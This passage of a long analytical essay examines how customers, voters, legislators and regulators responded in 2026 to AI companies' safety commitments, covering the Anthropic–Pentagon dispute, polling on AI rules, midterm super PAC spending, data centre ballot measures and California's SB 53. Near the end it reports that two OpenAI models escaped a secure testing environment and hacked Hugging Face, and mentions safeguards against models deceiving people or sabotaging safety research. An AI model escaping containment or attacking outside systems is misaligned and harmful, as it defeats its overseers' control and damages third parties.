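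The figures for longer periods are much harder to attribute to the dispute. By 2 March, Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year and daily sign-ups had quadrupled, but the clash with the Pentagon dominated only the last few days of those two months. Axios noted that several product launches had already made Claude popular with businesses. When Anthropic reported more than a million sign-ups a day, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude is adding over a million new users every day* listed both the controversy and the general growth of AI use as likely causes.

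Paying customers matter more to a company than downloads. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) reports that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, based on card payments by about 28 million American consumers. The steepest rise, from late January through February, coincided with the Super Bowl and much of the dispute with the Pentagon. But it began about a month before Anthropic's public refusal, so many of these people must have subscribed for other reasons. Former subscribers also returned in large numbers, which ContentGrip's *Anthropic’s Claude is gaining paying users fast but ChatGPT still leads* interprets as a sign that the product had improved. They may instead have already liked Claude and just been reminded of it.

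### Whether the shift lasted

Anthropic said its subscriber growth had continued into March, but there is little public evidence about what happened after that. There seem to be no published figures for how many paying ChatGPT customers cancelled over the contract, or how many of them had come back by the summer. The number who came back matters because a two-week boycott costs a company very little. ChatGPT still had more paying users than Claude after the surge.

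Trust in the two companies barely changed over the year to April 2026. According to Laughlin, Anthropic's net trust rose slightly and OpenAI's fell slightly, as would be expected if the dispute had affected trust. But Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. Even with 5,000 people each April, chance could easily produce a change of about 2 points for Anthropic or 3 for OpenAI, which is more than either score moved. The surveys are therefore consistent with the dispute having had either no effect on trust or a modest one.

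Results from other countries also suggest that the Pentagon contract did little lasting damage to ChatGPT's reputation. Over the same year, net trust in ChatGPT fell by 1.4 points in the United States, 3.1 in Canada and 6.5 in Australia, and rose by between 4 and 5 points in Britain, France and Germany. People outside the United States may have disliked the contract too, but if it had been a major cause of distrust, we would expect trust to have fallen most in the United States, where people were deleting the app and whose government might be doing the surveillance.

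Anthropic did much better in another ranking, the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in America. Axios reports that in 2026 Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI came 68th. In earlier years Harris asked people to score only companies they knew at least somewhat. If it did so again, Anthropic's score comes from a fairly small and probably well-informed group, since most Americans have no opinion on whether to trust the company. OpenAI's score would come from a much broader group, which includes more people who dislike AI in general. The ranking would then show that people who know Anthropic think well of it, not that Americans as a whole prefer it.

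Interviews a month after the dispute support this reading. Between 23 March and 3 April, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) asked 1,087 adults to say aloud whether they had strong feelings about any of six AI companies, naming each company's chatbot where it had one. Most people had little to say because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart. Several praised Anthropic for its stand on military and surveillance uses without being asked about the dispute, so some people had come to associate the company with it.

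### Agreement on the limits, division over the fight

When pollsters describe the dispute, many more people take a side. Change Research found in March that 47% of registered voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth, while 21% were not sure. Voters from military families split more evenly, 44% to 35%. Before answering, respondents learned that Anthropic's rules limited military uses of its technology "to prevent misuse", and that Hegseth thought AI companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. The description, as given in Change Research's summary, did not identify the forbidden uses. A voter could therefore support Anthropic without learning what it had promised, and "prevent misuse" describes its case fairly sympathetically.

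Answers differed greatly by party. The table compares Change Research's result with those of the survey Morning Consult ran for ITIF on 25 February, starting with the question least related to the companies and the administration.

| Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before lethal force (ITIF) | 81% | 81% | 0 points |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to set limits, even if the government disagrees (ITIF) | 73% | 65% | 8 |
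| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (ITIF) | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (ITIF, people aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth (Change Research) | 78% | 14% | 64 |

Democrats and Republicans agreed completely on the principle behind one of Anthropic's limits. They disagreed more as the questions got closer to the actual dispute, and most when the pollster presented the dispute as one between the company and a member of Trump's cabinet.

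The timing of the surveys may explain part of the jump in the last row. When Morning Consult ran its survey, Trump had not yet attacked Anthropic, and among Republicans who knew of the dispute, 39% called a penalty overreach and 44% called it necessary. By the time Change Research ran its survey, from 8 to 12 March, Trump had called Anthropic a radical left company, and Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. The two surveys asked different questions of different samples, so the difference between them doesn't measure a change in opinion. But it would fit with many Republicans taking their view of the dispute from the president.

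One voter who disagreed with Anthropic compared it to a fork maker forbidding its customers to eat right-handed. The voter was objecting to the idea that a supplier may set conditions on how customers use its product, so a better-drafted promise would not resolve the objection.

In the Harris ranking, however, Anthropic's score differed by only one point between the parties, while OpenAI's was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024. Taking a side against the administration does not seem to have made Anthropic a partisan brand, at least among people who knew it well enough to rate it. The Republicans in that group may have been mostly users who liked the product, and a reputation score covers much more than one dispute.

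### What the new customers were rewarding

Many of the reasons people gave for leaving ChatGPT were more about politics than any promise. Axios reports that some cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. *Quit ChatGPT*, a Guardian column urging readers to join the boycott, told them their subscriptions were "bankrolling authoritarianism". Both complaints would have applied even if OpenAI had signed a contract with much stricter limits.

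Customers would have found it difficult to choose between the companies based on their commitments. OpenAI claimed to have all of Anthropic's limits, one more limit, and better means of enforcing them. To check that claim, customers would have had to work out what "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" excludes, and few people will do that before choosing a chatbot.

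A customer could reasonably guess that Anthropic's limits were stricter than OpenAI's, because the government had punished Anthropic for refusing its terms and had given OpenAI a contract. Keeping those limits had also hurt Anthropic considerably, which made its commitment more believable. Someone could therefore have a good reason to switch to Claude because of the promise without having read either contract. Download figures can't be used to tell this person apart from someone who switched because they disliked Trump.

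Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, did not think Anthropic had earned the credit. She agreed that chatbots are too unreliable to control weapons, but told the Associated Press that Amodei "caused this mess", because Anthropic had spent years exaggerating what its models could do.

On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Within three days it had dropped that commitment and kept two less demanding ones, and Claude's downloads still doubled. Some customers who knew this may have cared more about its refusal to assist mass surveillance, and a few may have left over the pause promise without visibly changing the totals. But most people had not heard much even about the dispute, and the policy change got less attention. It seems very likely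 that the new customers were rewarding what Anthropic did in one public confrontation and gave little weight to its record on other promises.

The outcry seems to have changed what OpenAI promised. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* attributes the March amendment to pressure from employees who publicly questioned the deal and customers who cancelled. Altman admitted that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new clause covered purchased personal data, the gap in the law that Amodei had described four days earlier. Few ChatGPT users could have found that gap themselves. It looks as though a few people who understood the contract identified the problem, and a larger number of angry customers gave OpenAI a reason to fix it quickly. We do not know whether pressure from employees alone would have been enough.

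Customer pressure achieved more here than the penalty formula would predict from a loss of perhaps 1% of users. OpenAI could not know on 2 March whether the uninstalls would stop, and a company may respond to the fear of losing many more users. But the conditions were unusual. The story was widely covered, users could easily download a rival product, and OpenAI could respond by adding two paragraphs to a contract. A company would have to give up far more to restore a pause promise it had retreated from.

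### What an experiment could settle

Experiments could separate these motives much better than app data can. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people to choose between AI products after learning different things about the developers' safety commitments. The nearest evidence is the work on climate pledges described earlier, in which explaining a pledge did not change what shoppers would pay.

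A researcher could offer people a free month of one of two chatbots that perform equally well. The first group would learn nothing about the companies. The second would learn that one company limits military use of its model, the third that Trump had attacked that company, and the fourth both facts. If the second group chose that company more often than the first group did, the commitment would be attracting customers. If only the third and fourth groups did, they would be responding to the political conflict, and Democrats' and Republicans' choices would probably shift in opposite directions. Adding a group that learned about the withdrawn pause promise would show whether breaking a commitment loses as many customers as keeping one attracts. The researcher should also let some participants pay for a better model from the company with the worse record, because real customers seldom choose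 between equally good products.

Survey answers are a poor substitute for customers' actual choices, because a few words of description can change the answers. Most of Slingshot's respondents opposed the use of AI in war when the question described Anthropic's refusal and the company's punishment for it. When another question described the military's use of AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, the largest group was in favour.

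### Business buyers

The Pentagon, the customer that looked most closely at Anthropic's two limits, left because the company kept them. Its contract was worth up to $200 million. Most of Claude's new subscribers chose the plan that costs $20 a month, and about 830,000 of them would have to stay for a year to bring in the same amount.

The total damage may have been much larger. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Each billion equals the revenue from about 4.2 million people paying for that plan for a year. Anthropic has not proved the figure and, because it was suing the government, had good reason to estimate its losses generously. But the gain in consumer subscriptions is unlikely to have covered losses on that scale.

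These losses do not show that businesses dislike safety commitments. Hegseth had ordered military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic until Judge Lin blocked the order, and a contractor that depends on the Pentagon would have had reason to consider dropping Claude even if it admired the two limits. Claude's popularity with other companies does not show that they value such commitments either, since the product launches explain it at least as well. A bank that uses Claude to write software loses nothing from Anthropic's refusal to support autonomous weapons.

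The government has since made limits of this kind harder for any supplier to enforce. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June required companies to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. OpenAI had told the public that it could uphold its red lines partly because it would keep running and updating the programs that screen the military's use of its models. Depending on what counts as a modification, it may now need the Pentagon's permission to do so. Anyone who returned to ChatGPT because of the March amendment would know that the promise might have weakened only if they had noticed the June memo.

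## Whether voters and legislators respond

Voters can act on AI companies' conduct without giving up a useful product, by electing people who will turn voluntary commitments into law. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want such laws, but it is much less clear that this affects how they vote. Companies' safety commitments seem to have played almost no part in the November 2026 elections, though many voters turned against data centers.

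### Support for rules

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that in September 2026, 86% of American adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. It also found that 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Verasight found similar support for more specific rules in June, when 89% wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, 89% wanted independent reviews before deployment, and 81% would let the federal government block a risky system.

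Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a survey that the news agency ran with the research centre NORC. Another 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But few thought either party was better at handling AI, and 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling it.

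Some pollsters have an interest in the results. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for stronger rules, and Verasight sells surveys, so a striking result is good advertising. Quinnipiac, the Associated Press and NORC do not campaign on AI. In October a firm run by a Republican pollster tested ten safety measures in Iowa and Ohio, and each had the support of at least 73% of likely voters in both states. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that the firm's memo doesn't disclose who paid for the poll.

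Pollsters with no obvious stake also find these majorities, so the sponsors' interests cannot explain them. The campaigners at the AI Policy Institute even got some of the lowest figures, probably because of how they asked the questions.

### What the question adds

When people know little about a subject, a poll question can create the opinion it measures, as in the polls on the Pentagon dispute. Someone who has never thought about outside evaluation of AI models may reasonably say yes to a question that mentions "independent" evaluators and the "most powerful" systems, then drop that view when they hear the first argument against it.

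The table shows answers to several questions about checking AI models before release. The AI Policy Institute's figures come from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters.

| Proposal | In favour | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review of the most powerful systems (Verasight) | 89% | 12% | Not offered |
| Government safety testing (Stanciuc) | 85% in Iowa, 87% in Ohio | Not reported | Not reported |
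| Mandatory safety testing (AI Policy Institute) | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Required review rather than voluntary review (AI Policy Institute) | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| A formal review process (AI Policy Institute) | 65% | 19% | 16% |
| National-security testing by the federal government (AI Policy Institute) | 59% | 23% | 18% |

Verasight didn't offer a "not sure" option, which could explain most of the gap between the first row and the third. If we leave out the 16% who were unsure about mandatory testing, support among the rest is about 85%, close to Verasight's 89%. When people with no view have to choose a side, they seem to divide much like everyone else, which makes a majority look larger.

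Many people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, especially if they have no firm view. The institute asked voters to agree or disagree with three statements about keeping AI under control, and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. When it asked whether they supported or opposed individual proposals, between 59% and 71% supported each. The statements and the proposals covered different things, so the format explains only some of the difference.

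The alternative offered can matter even more. Among voters, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. When the institute offered a choice between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% did. The ban is stricter than what the 82% agreed to, but both would make companies wait for evidence of safety. A campaigner could therefore cite a real result to claim that 82%, 63% or 21% of voters want companies to wait.

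Pollsters often leave out a policy's drawbacks or mention one that respondents don't mind. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned that they might slow AI down, but 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, so for most respondents slower development is a benefit. The poll in Iowa and Ohio included a less welcome possibility, that the United States might not always be first in the AI race, and 67% in each state still preferred "reasonable" safety measures. The word "reasonable" will have raised support, because few people would oppose measures described that way.

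The wording changed the size of the majority but never reversed it. Voters favoured federal oversight by at least five to two in all eight of the institute's questions about it. A legislator can conclude that most Americans would rather have rules than not, but cannot assume that 89% would still back a particular bill after a well-funded campaign against it.

### Half the stock of every AI company

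Verasight also tested whether naming the senator who proposed a bill changed support for it. The bill would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Support was 64% among the 841 respondents randomly assigned to read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and 69% among the 849 who read only that "a Senator" had.

Support for the bill was five points lower with Sanders's name attached, but given the survey's margin of error, chance alone could produce a gap of about that size. The largest drop was among adults under 30, from 81% to 69%. One might have expected this group to like Sanders best, which is another reason to suspect noise. The name may also have moved people in both directions. With Sanders named, 24% strongly supported the bill and 15% strongly opposed it, compared with 21% and 12% without his name. If some people on the left became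 more supportive while others turned against the bill, the average would hide most of the effect. Verasight published a breakdown by age but not by party, so we can't check this.

The high support in both groups is more revealing. Giving the public a half stake in every AI company would be one of the largest transfers of private property in American history, and about two-thirds of people approved after reading a sentence about it. The question mentioned no costs or opponents and had no "not sure" option. When the same survey asked whether to trust Anthropic or the government to judge a model's safety, and let people say they knew too little, 56% chose that option.

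Opinion about safety rules looks firmer than opinion about the anonymous senator's plan, which most supporters favoured only "somewhat". In every age group, between 47% and 63% *strongly* supported making companies disclose their safety tests. More people seem to care about disclosure than about the senator's plan, though they may not know what the tests involve.

### Whether AI decides votes

People can support a rule without it affecting how they vote. *Salience* is how much weight an issue has when people vote or buy, as distinct from which side they take. Surveys usually measure it by asking which issue is most important. On election day, about 4 in 10 voters said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). All other issues, including AI, shared the remaining 3 in 10.

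*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which AI came last among 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about. The poll was for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician known for trying to regulate AI. The result is easier to believe because it was inconvenient for him.

The polls after the election seem to contradict each other. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said AI ranked last, at 1%, when his firm asked what had driven people's votes. But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) likewise reported that a majority had told exit pollsters data centres were a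 top issue.

Both figures could be right. Cygnal's counts only people who put AI above every other issue, whereas a voter can call several issues major factors. Someone worried about their electricity bill might choose "cost of living" from Cygnal's list and still tell NBC that data centres were a major factor. NBC's question covered data centres as well as AI, so its results can't show how many voters were thinking about safety.

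Cygnal's figure is probably the better guide to whether safety policy changes votes. A voter who ranks AI sixth will vote based on it only if the candidates are about equal on the first five issues, or if one candidate connects AI to a higher-ranked issue.

Voters must also be able to tell the candidates apart. In Iowa, 43% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 43% trusted Democrats more. This even split may be a fairly accurate reading of the parties. When Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI policy, the average Republican and the average Democrat were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centres (*Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). So a voter who wanted stricter safety testing would have learned little from a candidate's party, the shortcut that voters use most.

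More than seven in ten voters in Iowa and Ohio said they would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supported AI safety measures. The Republican candidates in both states, whom Newsweek had rated AI "boosters", then lost. But survey respondents considered this issue by itself, and Republicans lost in many other places for reasons that had little to do with AI.

### The money and the results

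Groups for and against regulation spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Gage counted $72.3 million in spending reported by AI-focused committees by 6 November, with $27.9 million from opponents of heavy regulation and $44.4 million from groups that wanted more regulation. The table is based on Gage's account.

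| Network | Main backers | What it wants | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Anna Brockman | One federal law that overrides state AI laws | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for leading developers | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
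| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI-industry money politically toxic | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Much of the money on both sides came from inside the industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First in the same year it withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI's president was among the largest donors to the other side, Leading the Future. Voters could have learned something about the two companies from these donations, but both groups worked through committees without AI in their names: "Think Big" and "American Mission" for Leading the Future, and "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values" for Public First.

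Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026) summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). One watchdog says the arrangement breaks disclosure rules. No published poll seems to have asked whether voters knew who paid for the advertisements they saw.

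AI policy was most clearly an issue in a Democratic primary in New York. Bores had written an AI regulation bill in the state legislature, and the two largest networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, about 42% of everything they spent on primaries. He lost to Micah Lasher in June. A single defeat can't show whether voters disliked his bill, believed the attacks on him, or preferred Lasher for other reasons. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

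The committees were more cautious in the general election. The Intercept found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A committee can claim a high success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the main cryptocurrency committee did this. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which counted crypto and AI committees together the day after the election, found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then.

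Public First's own record suggests that party mattered far more than AI. The network supported candidates of both parties because they favoured safety rules, and the Democrats won while most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by the industry group Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

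The third group's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. It is usually reported as 11 wins out of 11, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both committees opposed him. Of the ten different targets, nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. A national swing to the Democrats can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, who was a Democrat.

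Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day, or 87%, were AI boosters. To tell whether boosters were more likely to lose, we would also need the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters by chance.

The industry's biggest loss was the Senate race in South Carolina. Estimates of Leading the Future's spending for the Republican, Darline Graham, range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements that called her "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as the president's puppet and as caring more about promoting a data centre than about people's living expenses. The nickname connected AI to the cost of living and to Trump, both of which voters already cared about. Andrews did not need to explain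 what any company had promised, and no race in 2026 seems to have been decided by a broken safety commitment.

### Buildings that people can see

Opinion about data centres moved much faster than opinion about AI rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked largely the same people about both in the spring and summer of 2026.

| View | February–March | June–July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +12 points |
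| Strongly oppose them | 31% | 44% | +13 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5, within the margin of error |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 42% | 39% | −2.4, within the margin of error |

Opposition to data centres rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Comparing the same respondents over time, which removes the effect of changes in who took part, shows much the same increase. General pessimism about AI barely changed, so it does not explain the rise in opposition.

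On 3 November, voters sided against data centres on 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states. According to Mills, they approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or helped construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said there was not much difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions.

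These votes had consequences for local jobs and tax revenue, so they are better evidence of firm opinion than any survey. They still exaggerate how united the country is, because measures usually reach the ballot where people have already organised around a project, and almost 20 of the 41 were in Ohio. But national polls also show opposition. A May Gallup survey found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of people who voted opposed data centres.

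Voters can respond to a data centre more easily than to a safety commitment. People can see a data centre and hear about its effect on their water or electricity bills, and the decision to build it has a place and a date. They will not notice if a company weakens the protection of its model weights. A resident can object to a data centre without knowing which company will own it or what that company promised in 2023, and so needs none of the five levels of knowledge described at the start.

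*One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects also rose, from 41% to 53% in a year.

However, people can notice data centres without understanding them. Buchanan heard people in focus groups describe them as "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. For some voters, opposing a building may be the only way to object to AI. The AI Policy Institute's results support this. 57% of voters wanted a ban when the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the data centre's AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency standards. Those standards would not reduce noise or water use, so at least some of the opposition seems to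 be about the AI itself. The local measures did not offer voters this compromise.

### What legislators do with general concern

Legislators may respond to concern about AI even if voters know nothing about any company's record, because a legislator only has to fear that an opponent will use the issue. For the opponent's attack to work, voters need to learn how the legislator voted. That is a much simpler fact than whether a company kept its frontier safety policy, and the opponent will gladly pay to publicise it. "Data Center Darline" is an example of how cheaply a campaign can do this.

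The best example of politicians changing course is that of Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat. Opposition to local data centres grew nationally in the first half of 2026, and both men became more sceptical of the projects as the election approached. This change did not depend on voters knowing anything about AI companies' safety commitments. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and elsewhere, took the governors' shift as a sign of growing public resistance.

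Mamo admitted that he had not seen either governor's private polling, so they may have been responding to local officials, electricity shortages or their opponents rather than to public opinion. The change also did not clearly help them at the polls, since Shapiro won and Abbott lost. Other politicians may still have learned from Abbott's defeat. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all included hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. These governors will now have to decide how to act on those positions.

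The same response to concern about safety is much harder to find. By June, surveys showed large majorities for mandatory rules, and by September AI was prominent enough for the president to hold a signing ceremony. Yet the White House Accord that Trump announced five weeks before the election was voluntary. He evidently did not expect to lose many votes by asking companies to police themselves when most Americans wanted the law to do it. His party did lose Congress, but *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres, and not anger about the agreement, with helping the Democrats.

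Organised groups may be able to turn general concern about AI into legislation even if few voters base their vote on it. Days before the election, the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, said it was writing its own AI bill. Its leaders can study the subject for members who are worried about their jobs, and legislators who ignore them risk losing campaign workers and money as well as votes. But AI companies can apply the same kind of pressure. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, described the industry's message to politicians as "You can regulate us", but "don't really do too much".

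Legislators can satisfy general public concern most easily with a weak law. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but the question did not define the term. The institute's report describes several possibilities, including controlling access to specialised chips, withdrawing a model from its users, and cutting off a data centre's electricity. A legislator could vote for any of these and claim to have provided an off switch. Most of the 86% could not tell whether it would stop a system already running elsewhere.

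## Whether regulators, investors and employees can enforce promises the public does not know

Most people will never know what a frontier safety policy requires. Since January 2026, however, California has been able to take a large AI company to court for breaking its own published policy, even if no customer has read it. If laws like this work, it matters less that half of American voters don't recognise Anthropic's name. Investors and employees may also be able to hold a company to its promises without waiting for the public to act.

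A promise to the public is normally hard to enforce in court, because nobody gave the company anything in return for it. It becomes enforceable if a law requires the company to follow its own policy, or if the company repeats the promise in a binding agreement. Even without either, a company can face legal action if its promises mislead customers or investors.

### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires companies to follow their own policies. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text, defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

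Each of these companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of outside evaluators, but the company decides what to promise on each. A company could set a danger threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, and the law would hold the company only to that threshold.

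A large developer breaks the law if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, such as the report due with each new frontier model;
- makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith;
- fails to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days of discovering it;
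- fails to comply with its own framework.

The last item turns a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over these breaches, so a customer or watchdog group that finds one can only complain. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company covered. In the invented example of a company that saved $20 million by breaking a promise, the state would have to prove 20 separate violations and get the maximum penalty for each to cancel the gain. The law doesn't specify whether a month-long breach is one violation or thirty. However, a company may fear the lawsuit more than the fine, since it would probably have to hand over internal documents.

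Outsiders can't see most breaches, so SB 53 also protects some of the employees who can. A company may not punish staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on its response. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation themselves. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

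SB 53's protections do not cover an employee who goes to a journalist, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Insiders can therefore tell an official about a broken promise without the public ever hearing of it.

The promises Americans were most likely to have heard about in 2026 fall largely outside California's law. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon, California could not easily have used the law to hold the company to its two limits on military use.

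### The first complaint

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 almost as soon as the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

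OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

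Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. A California State Assembly analysis lists Encode among the sponsors of SB 53, so Calvin had an interest in strict enforcement. But even if the wording was unclear, as OpenAI maintains, a rule does little to constrain a release if the company can settle the rule's meaning in the same document that accompanies the release.

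The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. No lawsuit, penalty or public finding seems to have followed by early December. The office may have looked into the complaint and agreed with OpenAI, or it may still be investigating; outsiders cannot tell. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

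A later incident got a much more visible response. In July two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By early September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report. Bonta already had a binding agreement with OpenAI from 2025, when he cleared the company's restructuring. It requires security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety. OpenAI presumably can't change this agreement on its own, the way it can change its Preparedness Framework.

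The hack had a victim and made headlines, whereas the Midas complaint depended on how to interpret a sentence. Bonta said his office had been engaged with the incident from the start, so the office may not have needed the publicity. We can't learn much about quiet enforcement from cases like these, because outsiders can't count investigations that nobody announces.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but after the hack, in August 2026, it asked California to go further than the law and require developers to monitor models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, said such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

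### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As in California, large developers will have to follow their own published frameworks, but New York sets its own deadline of 72 hours for reporting critical safety incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also makes them file a disclosure statement and pay for the office that supervises them, but it has no chapter on whistleblowers.

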